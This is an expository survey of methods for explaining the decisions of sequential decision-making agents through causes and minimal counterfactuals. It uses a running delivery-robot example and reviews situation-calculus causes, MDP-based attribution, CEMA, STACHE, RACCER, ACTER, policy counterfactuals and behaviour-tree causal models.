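For the delivery robot, let φ be the condition that the battery is below 30. The detour at step 2 is the primary cause because it made φ true by taking the battery from 50 to 25. The detour uses 25 units, so it leaves the battery below 30 only if the battery starts below 55. If the detour was available throughout, the new condition is that the battery is below 55. Continuing at step 1 made this condition true by taking the battery from 60 to 50, so it is an indirect cause.

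This answer does not include the blocked corridor. Even if we added an action in which someone blocks the corridor between steps 1 and 2, it would not count as a cause, because the battery was already below 55 and the detour was already possible. It would count only if the model made a blocked corridor a precondition for taking the detour. Achievement causes explain how the battery came to be low, but they explain why the robot chose the detour only if we write its policy into the conditions for acting.

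*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) addresses this gap by adding goals and intentions to the logic. In its example, a rescue drone plans to fly through a thunderstorm it does not know about. A controller can tell the drone about the storm or ask it to adopt a new goal. The framework treats such messages as actions that change what the drone knows or intends, so they can be causes of what it does next.

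Khan and his co-authors also cover cases in which the record shows what an agent did but not how its surroundings responded. In their example, a robot sends a message, moves through two risky locations and ends up in a safe one. It became vulnerable to interference at some point, but the record does not show where. Moving to the first risky location "certainly causes" the vulnerability, because the robot either became vulnerable there or had to pass through there to reach the second. Moving to the second only "possibly causes" it, because the robot may have been vulnerable already. Sending the message and making the last move are not causes in any version of events.

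Liu and Belle propose a simpler, counterfactual definition. They look for the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two requirements:

- φ holds at the end of the stretch and from then on
- if we remove the stretch, along with any later actions that its removal makes impossible, φ does not hold

For the delivery robot, the stretch containing only step 1 fails because the battery was still at 50 when that step ended. The stretch covering steps 1 and 2 passes because the battery would have stayed at 60 without those steps. This agrees with the backward method's result. Liu and Belle proved that their stretch always contains all of Batusov and Soutchanski's achievement causes, but it can also contain other actions. If the robot had sounded its horn before setting off, the horn would be part of the cause because the stretch must start at the beginning of the run.

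Backup causes also give odd results. In one of Liu and Belle's examples, a robot picks up a fragile object and drops it, then picks up a second object, cools it until it is brittle and drops that too. On their account, the cause of something being broken includes picking up the second object, because the robot would still break that object if we removed only the first two actions. Liu and Belle acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive, and do not claim that their account is better than the others.

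### Causes in a planner's calculations

Many agents have no list of rules like the delivery robot's. They calculate which action has the best expected results, so a cause of their decision may be a reward or a probability and not only a feature of the current state. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, developed a framework for agents of this kind that use a Markov decision process. This is a model of a decision problem that specifies the possible states and actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward R(s, a, s′) for that transition, and a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from it if it always chooses the best action:

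V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Nashed and colleagues turn this calculation into a structural causal model, whose variables include the rewards, the probabilities and the final choice of action. They leave γ in the background, much as someone explaining a house fire would not mention the oxygen in the air. Their framework can cite four kinds of variable:

| Kind of variable | Example of a reason | What the method alters |
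|---|---|---|
| state factors | the battery is low | the state, with the policy fixed |
| rewards | one destination is worth little | the rewards, with the state fixed |
| transitions | turning right seldom leads where intended | the probabilities, with the state fixed |
| values | the action may lead to a very good future state | nothing; it ranks future states by their influence |

The entry for values is different because altering a value directly would make it inconsistent with the equation above. The method instead ranks future states by how much they contribute to the current state's value. This heuristic does not test whether a future state meets the definition of a cause.

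To find the other three kinds of cause, Nashed and colleagues use the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition in an algorithm called MeanRESP. It takes a candidate X and some set W of other variables, and proceeds as follows:

1. Alter W, and every part of W, without altering X. If the decision changes, discard this setting of W.
2. Otherwise, alter X as well. If the decision now changes, X is a cause.
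3. Add to X's responsibility score, dividing the contribution by 1 + |W|, where |W| is the number of other variables altered.

The score is high if many alternative values of X would change the decision and few other variables need to change along with it.

Nashed and colleagues first tried this on a robot moving around a grid with four goals. The robot had data on its location, how many steps it had left before breaking down, and whether its current cell was normal, dangerous or suitable for repairs. With two steps left, it turned left. The main cause of the turn was the number of steps left, with a score of 0.85, followed by the robot's location (0.68) and its being in a normal cell (0.60). If it had headed straight for the second goal, it would have broken down on the way.

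The analysis of rewards uncovered a likely design mistake. When the robot lost 1 point for each repair, the rewards for goals 1 and 3 were both causes of a left turn. When it gained 2 points instead, only the reward for goal 3 was a cause. The reward for goal 1 no longer mattered because the robot could collect points through repeated repairs and would never visit that goal.

Exact MeanRESP checks every combination of variables and values, so its running time grows very quickly with the size of the problem. The approximate version checks a random sample of them. It produces no false positives, because it gives a variable a positive score only after finding a case that satisfies the definition. It can miss causes, but Nashed and colleagues proved that after n samples the chance of missing one with a true score of ρ is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. After 10 samples, this limit is about 3% for a score of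 0.3 and 60% for a score of 0.05. In tests on LunarLander, the sampled version remained fast and accurate as the number of features and possible values grew.

The choice of definition can matter as much as the approximation. Nashed and colleagues compared scores based on the 2001 and 2005 definitions with Shapley values, a widely used way of dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, the scores under the two definitions had a correlation of only 0.39 with each other, while the 2001 scores had a correlation of 0.71 with Shapley values. Two systems that both follow Halpern and Pearl could therefore give a user different reasons for the same decision.

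The framework explains one decision at a time, in terms of the current state and the future the agent expects. For the delivery robot at step 3, it could cite the low battery but not the detour that drained it. It also explains why an agent chose an action, but not why an action with an uncertain outcome turned out as it did.

### Choosing among many causes

All these methods can find more causes than are useful in an explanation. A foil shortens the list, but maybe not enough. For example, the robot charged rather than continuing because its battery was at 25, it took the detour, the corridor was blocked, and it set out with only 60 units.

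One way to choose is to leave out what the listener already knows. Someone who watched the robot take the detour may want to hear about the charging threshold instead.

Another way to choose among causes is to prefer the abnormal one. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that structural equations leave out some of what matters to judgments of causation, and combined them with a theory of defaults, or assumptions about what normally happens. If the robot always sets out with 60 units and the corridor is rarely blocked, the obstruction is a better explanation than the initial charge, although both pass the but-for test.

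People may also prefer some kinds of cause to others. Nashed and colleagues asked about 200 people to rank explanations of a simulated car's behaviour. The participants ranked explanations that cited state factors highest, then those that cited future states, and ranked those that cited rewards or transition probabilities last.

### Roll back, simulate, correlate

CEMA, a system that Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built for settings such as traffic, combines the search for causes with the choice among them. It does not need a structural causal model, which would be hard to build and keep up to date for a road full of interacting cars. It needs only a simulator that can generate plausible continuations of a situation. Given a question such as "Why did you change lanes?", it works in three steps:

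1. **Roll back.** Return to a point before the car began the action in question.
2. **Simulate.** Generate many possible futures from that point, 100 in the main tests. For each one, record what every car did, whether the action in question occurred, and how the car scored on each component of its reward, such as travel time, acceleration and collisions.
3. **Correlate.** Find out what distinguishes the futures in which the action occurred from those in which it did not.

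The last step produces two kinds of explanation. A *mechanistic* explanation cites the behaviour of other cars. CEMA describes this behaviour with yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 decelerates" or "vehicle 1 is slower than us", and fits a logistic regression that uses them to predict whether the action occurs. It reports the features with the largest weights as the causes. It does this separately for the periods before and after the action began, since the same behaviour may have opposite effects at different times.

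A *teleological* explanation cites the car's own aims. For each component of the reward, CEMA calculates:

average in futures with the action − average in futures without it

It reports the components with the largest differences. For mechanistic explanations it rolls back to the start of the car's previous action, but for teleological ones only to just before the action in question.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four simulated driving scenarios for which experts had already written explanations. In one, another vehicle cut in front of the car and slowed down, and the car changed lanes. CEMA's teleological explanation was that changing lanes would shorten the journey, and its mechanistic explanation was that the other vehicle was slower and would decelerate and turn right. In another scenario, the car merged early onto a main road, and the main cause CEMA identified was that a vehicle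 on that road had stopped to let it in. CEMA's explanations agreed with the experts' in all four scenarios.

The researchers then added irrelevant traffic to the lane-changing scenario. With 20 vehicles, CEMA had 180 features to consider, most of which did not influence the car, and it still found the same main causes. The rankings also changed little when the researchers ran as few as five simulations or made the simulator's predictions less accurate. In a separate user study, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as ones written by other people.

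### Whether correlation picks out causes

CEMA's ranking rule comes from a psychological model by Quillien and Lucas. They propose that people choose which cause to mention by imagining alternatives not too different from what happened and picking the factor that correlates most strongly with the outcome. Because the model describes how people select among causes, it does not imply that everything that correlates with a decision is one of its causes.

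Suppose we simulate 100 runs of the delivery robot from the start of step 2, and the corridor is blocked in 40 of them. In those runs, the robot takes the detour, reaches step 3 with 25 units of battery, and charges. In the other 60 runs, it arrives with 40 units and continues. The blocked corridor, the detour and the low battery therefore all correlate perfectly with charging. All three are causes, but correlation gives no reason to rank one above another.

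Now suppose a warning lamp lights up whenever the corridor is blocked, but the robot cannot detect it. The lamp correlates perfectly with charging too, but it is not a cause, because switching it off in a blocked corridor would not change what the robot does. Running more simulations would not reveal that the lamp is not a cause. CEMA's stable rankings are therefore evidence that it needs few samples, but not that the features it ranks highly are causes.

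Correlation can also miss real causes. The robot starts with 60 units in all 100 runs, so its initial charge cannot correlate with anything, even though it passes the but-for test. If we rolled back only to the start of step 3, the battery would be at 25 in every simulation, so correlation would miss it too.

CEMA's driving tests are less vulnerable to these problems than the lamp example might suggest, because the simulator draws a goal and a trajectory at random for each of the other vehicles, much as in a randomized experiment. If the car changes lanes more often when vehicle 1 follows a particular trajectory, that trajectory probably influences the decision. But the features within a trajectory are not independent. A vehicle about to turn right also slows down, and correlation cannot show which of the two the car responded to.

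Some features may even be effects of the decision. For example, changing lanes allows the car to speed up, so "Vehicle 1 is slower than us" may be true after the lane change partly because the car changed lanes.

The teleological comparison has a similar weakness. Gyevnar and colleagues model it on the average treatment effect in randomized trials, but the car's planner does not choose its actions at random. If it brakes mainly in futures where traffic is heavy, journeys will be longer in the futures with braking partly because of the traffic. Even an accurate comparison shows only what the action achieves. That is a good guide to why this car acted, because its planner chooses actions by their expected rewards, but it would be a poor guide to why the delivery robot acted, because the robot follows a fixed threshold.

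Interventions can correct many of these errors. One could use correlation to shortlist conditions, then alter each one separately in the simulator and keep those that change the decision. This would rule out the warning lamp and keep the corridor, the detour and the battery. For the lane change, it would mean simulating one vehicle that slows down without turning and another that turns without slowing down.

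## The smallest alteration that would have changed the decision

Alongside its factual cause, each entry in a paired account has a minimal counterfactual. So far, this has been the nearest situation in which the agent would have decided otherwise, but the same optimisation works for other kinds of alteration:

the z′ that makes d(z, z′) smallest, subject to the result changing as required

Here z is whatever we allow to differ from what happened, and d is again the measure of distance. Besides the agent's situation, researchers have altered its actions and its policy, which *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) treats as separate lines of work. An alteration of any of the three kinds would have stopped the delivery robot from charging at step 3:

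| What we alter | Alteration | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| the situation | battery at 30 at step 3, not 25 | the robot continues and arrives with an empty battery |
| the actions | charge at step 2, not detour | the robot continues, having charged one step earlier |
| the policy | charge below 25, not below 30 | the robot continues and runs out of power on the last leg |

The first row helps explain why the robot charged. The other two are closer to advice. Most methods that alter actions or policies look for a better outcome, such as a car not crashing, but they can still help explain a decision if the outcome to avoid is the decision itself.

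In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and describes counterfactual methods as under-represented.

### Altering the situation

STACHE (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the nearest state in which an agent would have acted differently. It uses only the action the policy chooses in any given state, not the policy's internals. The policy must always choose the same action in the same state.

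The user first describes the state as a list of variables and marks each one as numerical, like a battery level, or categorical, like a colour. The distance between two states is then:

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical variables + the number of categorical variables that differ

A battery at 30 is therefore 5 away from a battery at 25, and a blocked corridor is 1 away from a clear one. The search works outwards from the actual state:

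1. Look at every state one unit away.
2. If the agent would take the same action there, add that state to the "robustness region" and go on to its neighbours.
3. If the agent would act differently, record the state as a counterfactual and search no further from it.

The search reaches nearer states first, so the first counterfactual it finds is the nearest. For the delivery robot at step 3, if battery levels are whole numbers, the robustness region contains 60 states: the 30 levels from 0 to 29, each with the corridor clear or blocked. Two states lie just outside it, both with the battery at 30. The robot would continue if the corridor were clear and take the detour if it were blocked. The state with the clear corridor is the minimal counterfactual because it is 5 units away, while the other is 6.

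Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on Taxi, a small game in which a taxi collects a passenger and takes them to a destination. They compared untrained, half-trained and fully trained agents. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, both trained agents chose to pick the passenger up, and the robustness region had three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one square or putting the passenger elsewhere changed the decision. A competent agent should behave this way, because whether to pick up the passenger depends on where the passenger is, not on where they want to go.

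In another state, the taxi still had to drive to the passenger. The fully trained agent correctly drove south, and its region contained 125 states. The half-trained agent drove north, away from the passenger, and any one-unit alteration changed its action. A small region therefore reflected necessary precision in the earlier state but erratic behaviour in this one, so a region's size means little unless we know what the action requires.

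The answer also depends on how the user describes the state. The minimal counterfactual at step 3 is 5 units away if the robot's battery is described by a level, but only 1 if it is described as "low" or "sufficient". The search takes longer as the region grows, so Elashkin and Grumberg also provide a shorter version that stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals.

### Situations the agent could reach

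STACHE's counterfactuals may be situations the agent could never have got into. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, had already argued that this makes similarity a poor guide for sequential tasks. Two states can look almost identical and be many actions apart, for instance if there is a wall between two neighbouring squares. Their method looks for a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state to one where the agent would choose the foil. It adds up three penalties:

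L = αR + βF + γS

- **R, reachability:** the number of actions in A
- **F, fidelity:** 1 − the probability that the agent would choose those actions
- **S, stochastic certainty:** 1 − the probability that the agent would choose the foil after them

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each penalty. RACCER builds a tree of possible futures, searching more in branches that look promising, and returns the valid state with the lowest total penalty.

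Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which trains a neural network to turn a state where the agent takes one action into a similar state where it takes another. In two small grid games, the agent chose the foil in all of RACCER's counterfactual states, but in only 58% and 46% of GANterfactual-RL's. RACCER found no answer for 200 of the 900 questions, though in 152 of those cases a well-trained agent would never have chosen the foil. RACCER also scored far better on its own three penalties, but this is weaker evidence because GANterfactual-RL received the worst possible score whenever its counterfactual did not appear in a search tree of limited depth.

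RACCER's drawback for explaining past decisions is that it searches for what could happen next, rather than what could have been different. Suppose we ask why the delivery robot charged at step 3 instead of continuing. One answer is that charging leads to a state where the robot would continue. This answer gets a nearly perfect score because it involves only one action, which the robot is certain to take, and the robot is certain to continue afterwards. But knowing that the robot will continue once it has charged does not explain why it charged.

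*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes a counterfactual method called Rewind, which goes back several steps and looks for other actions that would have changed the current decision. The paper tests Rewind on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, in which an agent decides how to move bikes between five stations based on 38 features. The paper also tests RACCER, GANterfactual-RL and Advance, a forward-looking counterpart to Rewind that uses the same faster search.

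| Method | Average time per counterfactual | Share of features changed | Share of plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 1 millisecond, after hours of training | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

All of these alterations change many features. Even RACCER changed about 12 of the 38, and Rewind changed about 23, probably because time passes and the demand for bikes changes while the agent acts. A state only a few actions away can therefore differ in more ways than a person could take in.

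Rewind also keeps the requirement that the agent be likely to choose the altered actions. An agent like the delivery robot always does the same thing in the same state, so the probability that it would have acted differently is zero unless something in its surroundings changes too.

### Altering the actions

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) aim to explain failures by finding a similar sequence of actions that would have avoided them. In their example, a car hits the vehicle in front. The car would not have crashed if it had been in the lane to its left or right, so both are valid altered situations. However, another vehicle occupied the left lane, so only a move to the right could have prevented the crash.

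ACTER goes back k steps from the failure and looks for a sequence that satisfies five criteria:

- **validity:** it avoids the failure when everything outside the agent's control, such as the weather, stays as it was
- **proximity:** its actions are close to the original ones
- **sparsity:** it changes few actions
- **stochastic uncertainty:** it would probably also work if outside conditions were different
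- **recency:** its changes come shortly before the failure

Validity is compulsory, but the other four criteria can conflict. ACTER uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies and recombines candidate sequences, instead of combining the criteria into one distance. It keeps the sequences that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another, so the user receives several answers. When the agent has a fixed set of actions, proximity and sparsity both count changes, so they measure the same thing.

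In the first test, a highway simulation, the agent crashed in 247 runs. ACTER searched the last five actions before each crash and found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes. Five simpler methods each picked one important step and tried other actions there, and the best of them found a way to avoid 53%. ACTER changed 1.5 actions on average, while the simpler methods changed one. Its changes would also have worked in 85% of simulations in which other vehicles behaved differently, compared with 76% for the best simpler method.

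In the second test, an agent growing a tomato plant let it die in 62 runs. ACTER found an alternative for every run, often just harvesting sooner, but one of the simpler methods found one for 92% of them. Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER's answers held up best under changed conditions in both tests. Their results for the tomato test do not support this, because every method that found any answers, including ACTER, scored zero on this measure.

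Counting changed actions works badly when actions are quantities, such as doses of insulin, because a tiny adjustment counts as much as a tenfold increase. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add up the relative changes:

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

The small number δ prevents division by zero. The goal is to find the sequence with the smallest D that earns a higher total reward than the original. In the paper's example, an agent gives a simulated diabetes patient a dose of insulin every three minutes for an hour and earns a reward of 12.8 for controlling blood glucose. An alternative sequence at a distance of 1.13 earns 13.7. If spread evenly over the hour's 20 doses, that distance would be a change of about 6% in each. The alternative also follows a medical rule that fixes the dose at 0.03 units whenever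 glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

Because the measure uses relative change, doubling a dose of 0.03 units counts about as much as doubling a dose of 3, and giving insulin where the agent gave none counts as an enormous change if δ is small. The measure therefore favours adjusting large doses over adding new ones, whether or not that makes medical sense.

To solve the problem, Dong and colleagues train a new policy using TD3, an existing learning algorithm for continuous actions. The new policy earns the usual reward minus a penalty of λD at the end of each run. Because training balances reward against this penalty, the policy's answer need not be the smallest change that helps, and may not help at all. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) adds that an end-of-run signal may provide too little feedback in long tasks.

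On LunarLander, where the actions set the power of a spacecraft's engines, the method found at least one better run for 81% of test cases in a single environment and 82% across environments with different gravity. But running the original agent again produced one for 61% and 50%, so many of the improvements may have little to do with the alterations. When the engines had to stay off at low sideways speeds, the method's success rates fell to 31% and 42%, below the original agent's. Each test set had only 12 runs.

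Other researchers limit the number of changed actions to k. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) instead seek the fewest changes that would work under every model consistent with the data.

### Altering the policy

An altered sequence of actions applies to one run. An altered policy applies to every run, including ones in which chance takes the agent somewhere else. Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a policy that reaches a bad state too often and find the closest policy that keeps the probability at or below a limit γ:

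the π′ that makes d(π, π′) smallest, subject to P(reaching the bad state under π′) ≤ γ

Their policies choose each action with a certain probability. The change at one state is half the sum of the changes in these probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers combine three ways of summarising the changes:

- d₀, the number of states at which the policy changes
- d₁, the average change over all states
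- d∞, the largest change at any state

In the main example, an impatient client applies for a loan and ends up without one 41.1% of the time, partly because the client often quits when asked to rework the application. The limit is 20%. The closest policy that meets this limit lowers the probability of quitting at that request from 70% to 14% and changes nothing else. Here d₀ is 1, d₁ is 0.14 and d∞ is 0.56.

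This is not the smallest change by every measure. The largest single change could be as low as 0.51, but only if the client also behaved differently at other points. A single big change is better by one measure, while several moderate changes are better by another. Kobialka and colleagues weight the three measures equally, which is a choice about what users want and can't be derived from the loan process.

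Finding the policy means solving for its action probabilities and the resulting probabilities of failure at the same time. These unknowns multiply each other, so the problem is not convex, and a solver that works by small improvements may stop at an answer that is not the best. The researchers nevertheless solved problems built from two sets of real loan applications in about a second on average. In one case, the solution reduced the probability of a bad outcome from 0.64 to 0.09, mainly by having the client stay in the process after the first offer.

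Much larger models, built from Spotify listening sessions, were harder. Attempts often took little time when the limit was impossible to meet or already met. But for limits of 0.2 and 0.3, every attempt on models built from half or more of the data ran out of time.

An earlier method, COUNTERPOL, dates from 2023. As Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, restate it, COUNTERPOL looks for the policy most like the original that would achieve a target level of performance R:

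the π′ that makes |J(π′) − R| + k · KL(π‖π′) smallest

J is the policy's expected total reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. k sets the balance between reaching the target and staying close to the original policy. To reach distant targets, COUNTERPOL periodically starts measuring the divergence from its latest policy instead of the original one, but the final policy is then not guaranteed to be the closest one to the original.

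KL also doesn't suit every agent, because it becomes infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took. Lowering the delivery robot's charging threshold from 30 to 25 would therefore count as an infinite change, although it affects only five battery levels.

Rachum and colleagues suggest replacing total reward with a measure of a particular behaviour, such as how readily a car speeds up when another vehicle is close ahead. The altered policy would then show where the car has to act differently to reduce that behaviour. They have not yet implemented this.

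### Choosing a measure

The table below compares three alterations that passed the but-for test for the robot's charging at step 3. Each changes one variable. Counting variables, as Love and colleagues do for behaviour trees, therefore cannot choose between the nearby cause and the distant ones. Other measures do choose, but they disagree:

| Measure | Battery at 30 at step 3 | Corridor clear at step 2 | Battery at 65 at step 1 |
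|---|---|---|---|
| variables changed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| size, with battery in single units | 5 | **1** | 5 |
| size, with battery in tens of units | **0.5** | 1 | **0.5** |
| steps before the decision | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| later levels and decisions affected | **1** | 3 | 3 |
| undoes something unusual, if the corridor is rarely blocked | no | **yes** | no |
| under the control of whoever charges the robot before it sets out | no | no | **yes** |

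The second and third rows are the most worrying because changing the unit of measurement changes the answer. A battery level and the state of a corridor have no natural common scale, so any distance that adds them together depends on an unstated judgment about how much charge is equivalent to a clear corridor.

Probability is no easier to use, because there are several probabilities one could measure. RACCER measures how likely the agent is to take the necessary actions and how likely the foil is afterwards. Another option is to measure how likely the altered circumstances were in the first place. If the corridor is clear on 99 days out of 100 and the robot always sets out with 60 units of battery, a clear corridor is a much more probable alteration than a battery at 65.

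Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, combine several measures to explain the behaviour of smart homes. They first discard changes the user cannot control, unless there are no others, and exclude any explanation with more than three changes. They then score the remaining candidates on how many changes they contain, how recent those changes are, how many further changes they would cause in the system, and how unusual the events involved are. A standard formula ranks the candidates by overall similarity to an ideal one.

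Their own example shows the danger of putting controllability first. Alice finds a lamp on when she expected it to be off. One rule is keeping it on because it is after 5 p.m. (priority 4), and another because the sun has set (priority 2). Two other rules would turn it off, one in sunny weather (priority 1) and one when the room is empty (priority 3). Alice cannot change the time or the weather, so the explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty.

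That is false under these rules, because only the active rule with the highest priority takes effect. The empty-room rule has priority 3, and the rules keeping the lamp on have priorities 2 and 4, so one of them outranks it whether high or low numbers take precedence. Every alteration that would have changed the decision involves the time, the sun or the weather. Controllability can help choose among alterations that change the result, but whether an alteration does so still has to be checked.

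Even with a fixed measure, several alterations may tie for smallest. STACHE returns all of them. COUNTERPOL returns one, and Rachum and colleagues warn that it may return a different one if the search starts somewhere else. Near-ties are also common. When Kobialka and colleagues asked for several different policies, the later ones were about as close to the original as the first but changed different actions. Someone who sees only one alteration could easily mistake it for the only way to change the result.

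### Cause or decision boundary?

Elashkin and Grumberg write that understanding the "precise cause" of a decision means isolating the factors responsible. They make a different claim when they say that minimal counterfactuals mark the "decision boundary", the line between states where the agent takes one action and those where it takes another.

If the smallest alteration changes a single variable, that variable passes the but-for test. It is therefore a cause under Halpern's modified definition, provided that the model of the agent is right.

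This reasoning fails when the smallest alteration involves several variables. Suppose a more cautious robot continues if its battery is at 60 or above, or at 30 or above with a clear corridor, and otherwise stops. It has stopped in front of a blocked corridor with its battery at 25. By STACHE's measure, the smallest alteration that would make it continue is raising the battery to 30 and clearing the corridor, a distance of 6. Raising the battery to 60 would also work, but is a distance of 35. Under Halpern's definition, the low battery is a cause by itself because changing it alone would be enough. The smallest alteration also includes clearing the corridor, but the blocked corridor is not a cause, because clearing it with the battery at 25 would have made no difference.

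A single-variable answer can also mislead if nobody has specified a foil. When the original delivery robot takes the detour at step 2 with its battery at 50, the smallest alteration that would change its decision is clearing the corridor. If its battery had been at 30, a drop to 29 would have been an equally small alteration, because the robot would then have charged. The same line of the policy produces the detour at either battery level, so the battery appears in the second answer only because it was close to the charging threshold. Asking why the robot took the detour instead of continuing removes the battery from the answer.

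Specifying a foil does not help explain events from earlier in the run. STACHE's answer at step 3 is a battery at 30, and it would be the same whether the battery had leaked or the robot had started the day with 25 units. A decision boundary is a property of the policy, so its location doesn't show how the agent came to be on one side of it.

The boundary is still worth knowing. The factual cause of the robot's charging is that its battery was at 25, but this would be equally true if the threshold were 26 or 60. Only the counterfactual shows that the robot would not have charged with 5 more units of battery.

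## Joining the pairs into an account of the whole run

Both entries in the delivery robot's paired account are correct, but neither shows that the detour had left the battery low. To join the two, we have to trace the reason for one decision back to an earlier one. Love and colleagues do this for robots controlled by behaviour trees.

### How a behaviour tree makes decisions

A behaviour tree sends a signal, called a tick, at regular intervals from its root through its branches to the leaves at their ends. A condition leaf checks whether something is true, and an action leaf carries out a command. Each leaf then returns "success" or "failure" to the node above it, or "running" if it has not finished its action.

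The nodes above the leaves determine which leaves the tick reaches. Love and colleagues use two kinds:

- A sequence runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that doesn't succeed. It succeeds only if all of them do.
- A fallback also runs its children from left to right, but stops at the first one that doesn't fail. It fails only if all of them do.

The delivery robot's policy looks like this as a behaviour tree:

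- Fallback
  - Sequence 1: "battery below 30?", then charge
  - Sequence 2: "corridor blocked?", then take the detour
  - Continue

Suppose the tree ticks once per step. At step 2, the battery is at 50, so the first check fails, which makes sequence 1 fail. The fallback then tries sequence 2, where the check succeeds and the robot takes the detour. Because sequence 2 succeeds, the tick never reaches "continue".

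### Turning the tree into a causal model

The robot's log records what each node returned, as well as actions and state changes. It treats each node execution as one unit of time, so it preserves the order of events within a tick.

The causal model has two variables for every node in the tree: whether the node ran, and what it returned. Action leaves have a third, for the action they chose. The structure of the tree determines many of the links between these variables:

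- The first child of a node runs whenever its parent does.
- In a sequence, each later child runs only if the child before it succeeded. In a fallback, it runs only if the child before it failed.
- What a sequence or fallback returns depends on what its children returned.

The tree does not show how its leaves interact with the robot's surroundings, so the designers have to describe this themselves. For each leaf, they list the variables it reads, the variables it can change and the actions it can choose. They also describe how the variables affect each other, such as how a person's attention affects their engagement in the memory exercise. The designers don't have to write an equation for each leaf's decisions, because the program can run the leaf again on different inputs and record what it does.

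The model needs several copies of each state variable. The robot's battery level after the detour depends on its level before, so the detour leaf both reads the battery level and changes it. With a single battery variable, the links would run in a circle from the battery to the detour and back, and there would be no order in which to calculate the values. Separate copies remove the circle:

battery before → detour → battery after

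The model covers one tick at a time. The last copy of each variable in one tick provides the first copy in the next.

### Searching for a reason

Suppose someone asks why the robot did not continue at step 3. The fact is that the "continue" leaf did not run, and the foil is that it did. The program searches for an answer as follows:

1. Go through the log from the beginning to restore every variable to its value at the time in question.
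2. Keep only the variable in the question and its ancestors, which are the variables that affect it directly or through others.
3. Set one ancestor to each of its other possible values in turn, and recalculate everything that depends on it. For this purpose, divide continuous variables into a limited number of values.
4. Record every alteration that produces the foil.
5. If there are none, alter two ancestors at a time, then three, up to a fixed limit. Stop at the first number that gives an answer, and return all the answers of that size.

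One answer for step 3 is:

| Reason | Altered reason | Resulting decision |
|---|---|---|
| battery at 25 | battery at 30 | continue |

The search also returns facts about the tree itself. One is that the check "battery below 30?" succeeded, since the robot would have continued if the check had failed. Another is that the charging succeeded, since the fallback would otherwise have moved on to the other branches and reached "continue". These answers could help an engineer debug the tree, but are of little use to someone waiting for a parcel.

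Such answers can also hide the ones a user wants. In the version where the robot detours if the corridor is blocked or the floor is wet, suppose both are true and one leaf checks for both. Clearing the corridor alone would not make the robot continue, and neither would drying the floor alone. Changing the result of the check would, and because that is a single change, the search stops there and never tries a clear corridor and a dry floor together. The search would move on to pairs and find both conditions only if the user then asked why the check succeeded.

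### Following a reason back to an earlier step

Love and colleagues turn each answer into a possible next question. If the robot charged because its battery was at 25, and would have continued at 30 or above, the follow-up is:

why(b₃ = 25, b₃ ≥ 30)

The battery level at the start of step 3 is the last copy from step 2, so the program searches the model of step 2. It identifies the blocked corridor as the cause of that level, since a clear corridor would have left the battery at 40, and this connects the charging to the detour.

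Another answer the search finds is that the battery was at 50 when step 2 began, and a level of 55 would have left 30 after the detour. If the user asks why it was at 50, the search goes back to step 1. The questions end at something with no cause in the model, such as the obstruction in the corridor. A less helpful answer is that the battery could have been at 20 when step 2 began, because the robot would then have charged a step earlier.

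The user decides which answer to pursue. To produce a joined account automatically, the program would need a rule for choosing among the answers, such as preferring those that lead to an earlier change point.

Each link also depends on three assumptions:

- The log is complete. If someone swapped the robot's battery between two steps and the log missed it, the program would restore the wrong battery level and search from a situation that never occurred.
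- The causal graph is correct. If the designers forgot to list the battery among the things the detour changes, the search could not trace the low battery to the blocked corridor.
- The functions are deterministic, meaning that they always give the same result for the same inputs. The search runs parts of the tree again and treats the result as what would have happened, which may be wrong if the robot's wheels sometimes slip. Love and colleagues consider this probably their method's biggest limitation, and suggest using probabilities instead.

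### What the search costs

The number of variables in the causal model, N, grows at most in proportion to the number of state variables times the number of nodes in the tree. If each variable has up to R alternative values, the number of ways to alter D variables at once is:

(N choose D) × Rᴰ

The program may have to recalculate almost all N variables after each alteration, so the amount of computation rises steeply with D. In a model with 177 variables and five alternative values for each, there are 885 ways to alter one variable and 389,400 ways to alter two. Most searches need much less computation than this because they cover only the ancestors and stop at the first alteration that works.

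### How well it recovers known causes

Love and colleagues tested whether their method could find a cause they had planted. They ran a behaviour tree, changed one variable in the starting state and ran it again. At the first point where the two runs differed, they used the method to explain why the second run had not continued as the first had. The method passed if its explanations included the changed variable.

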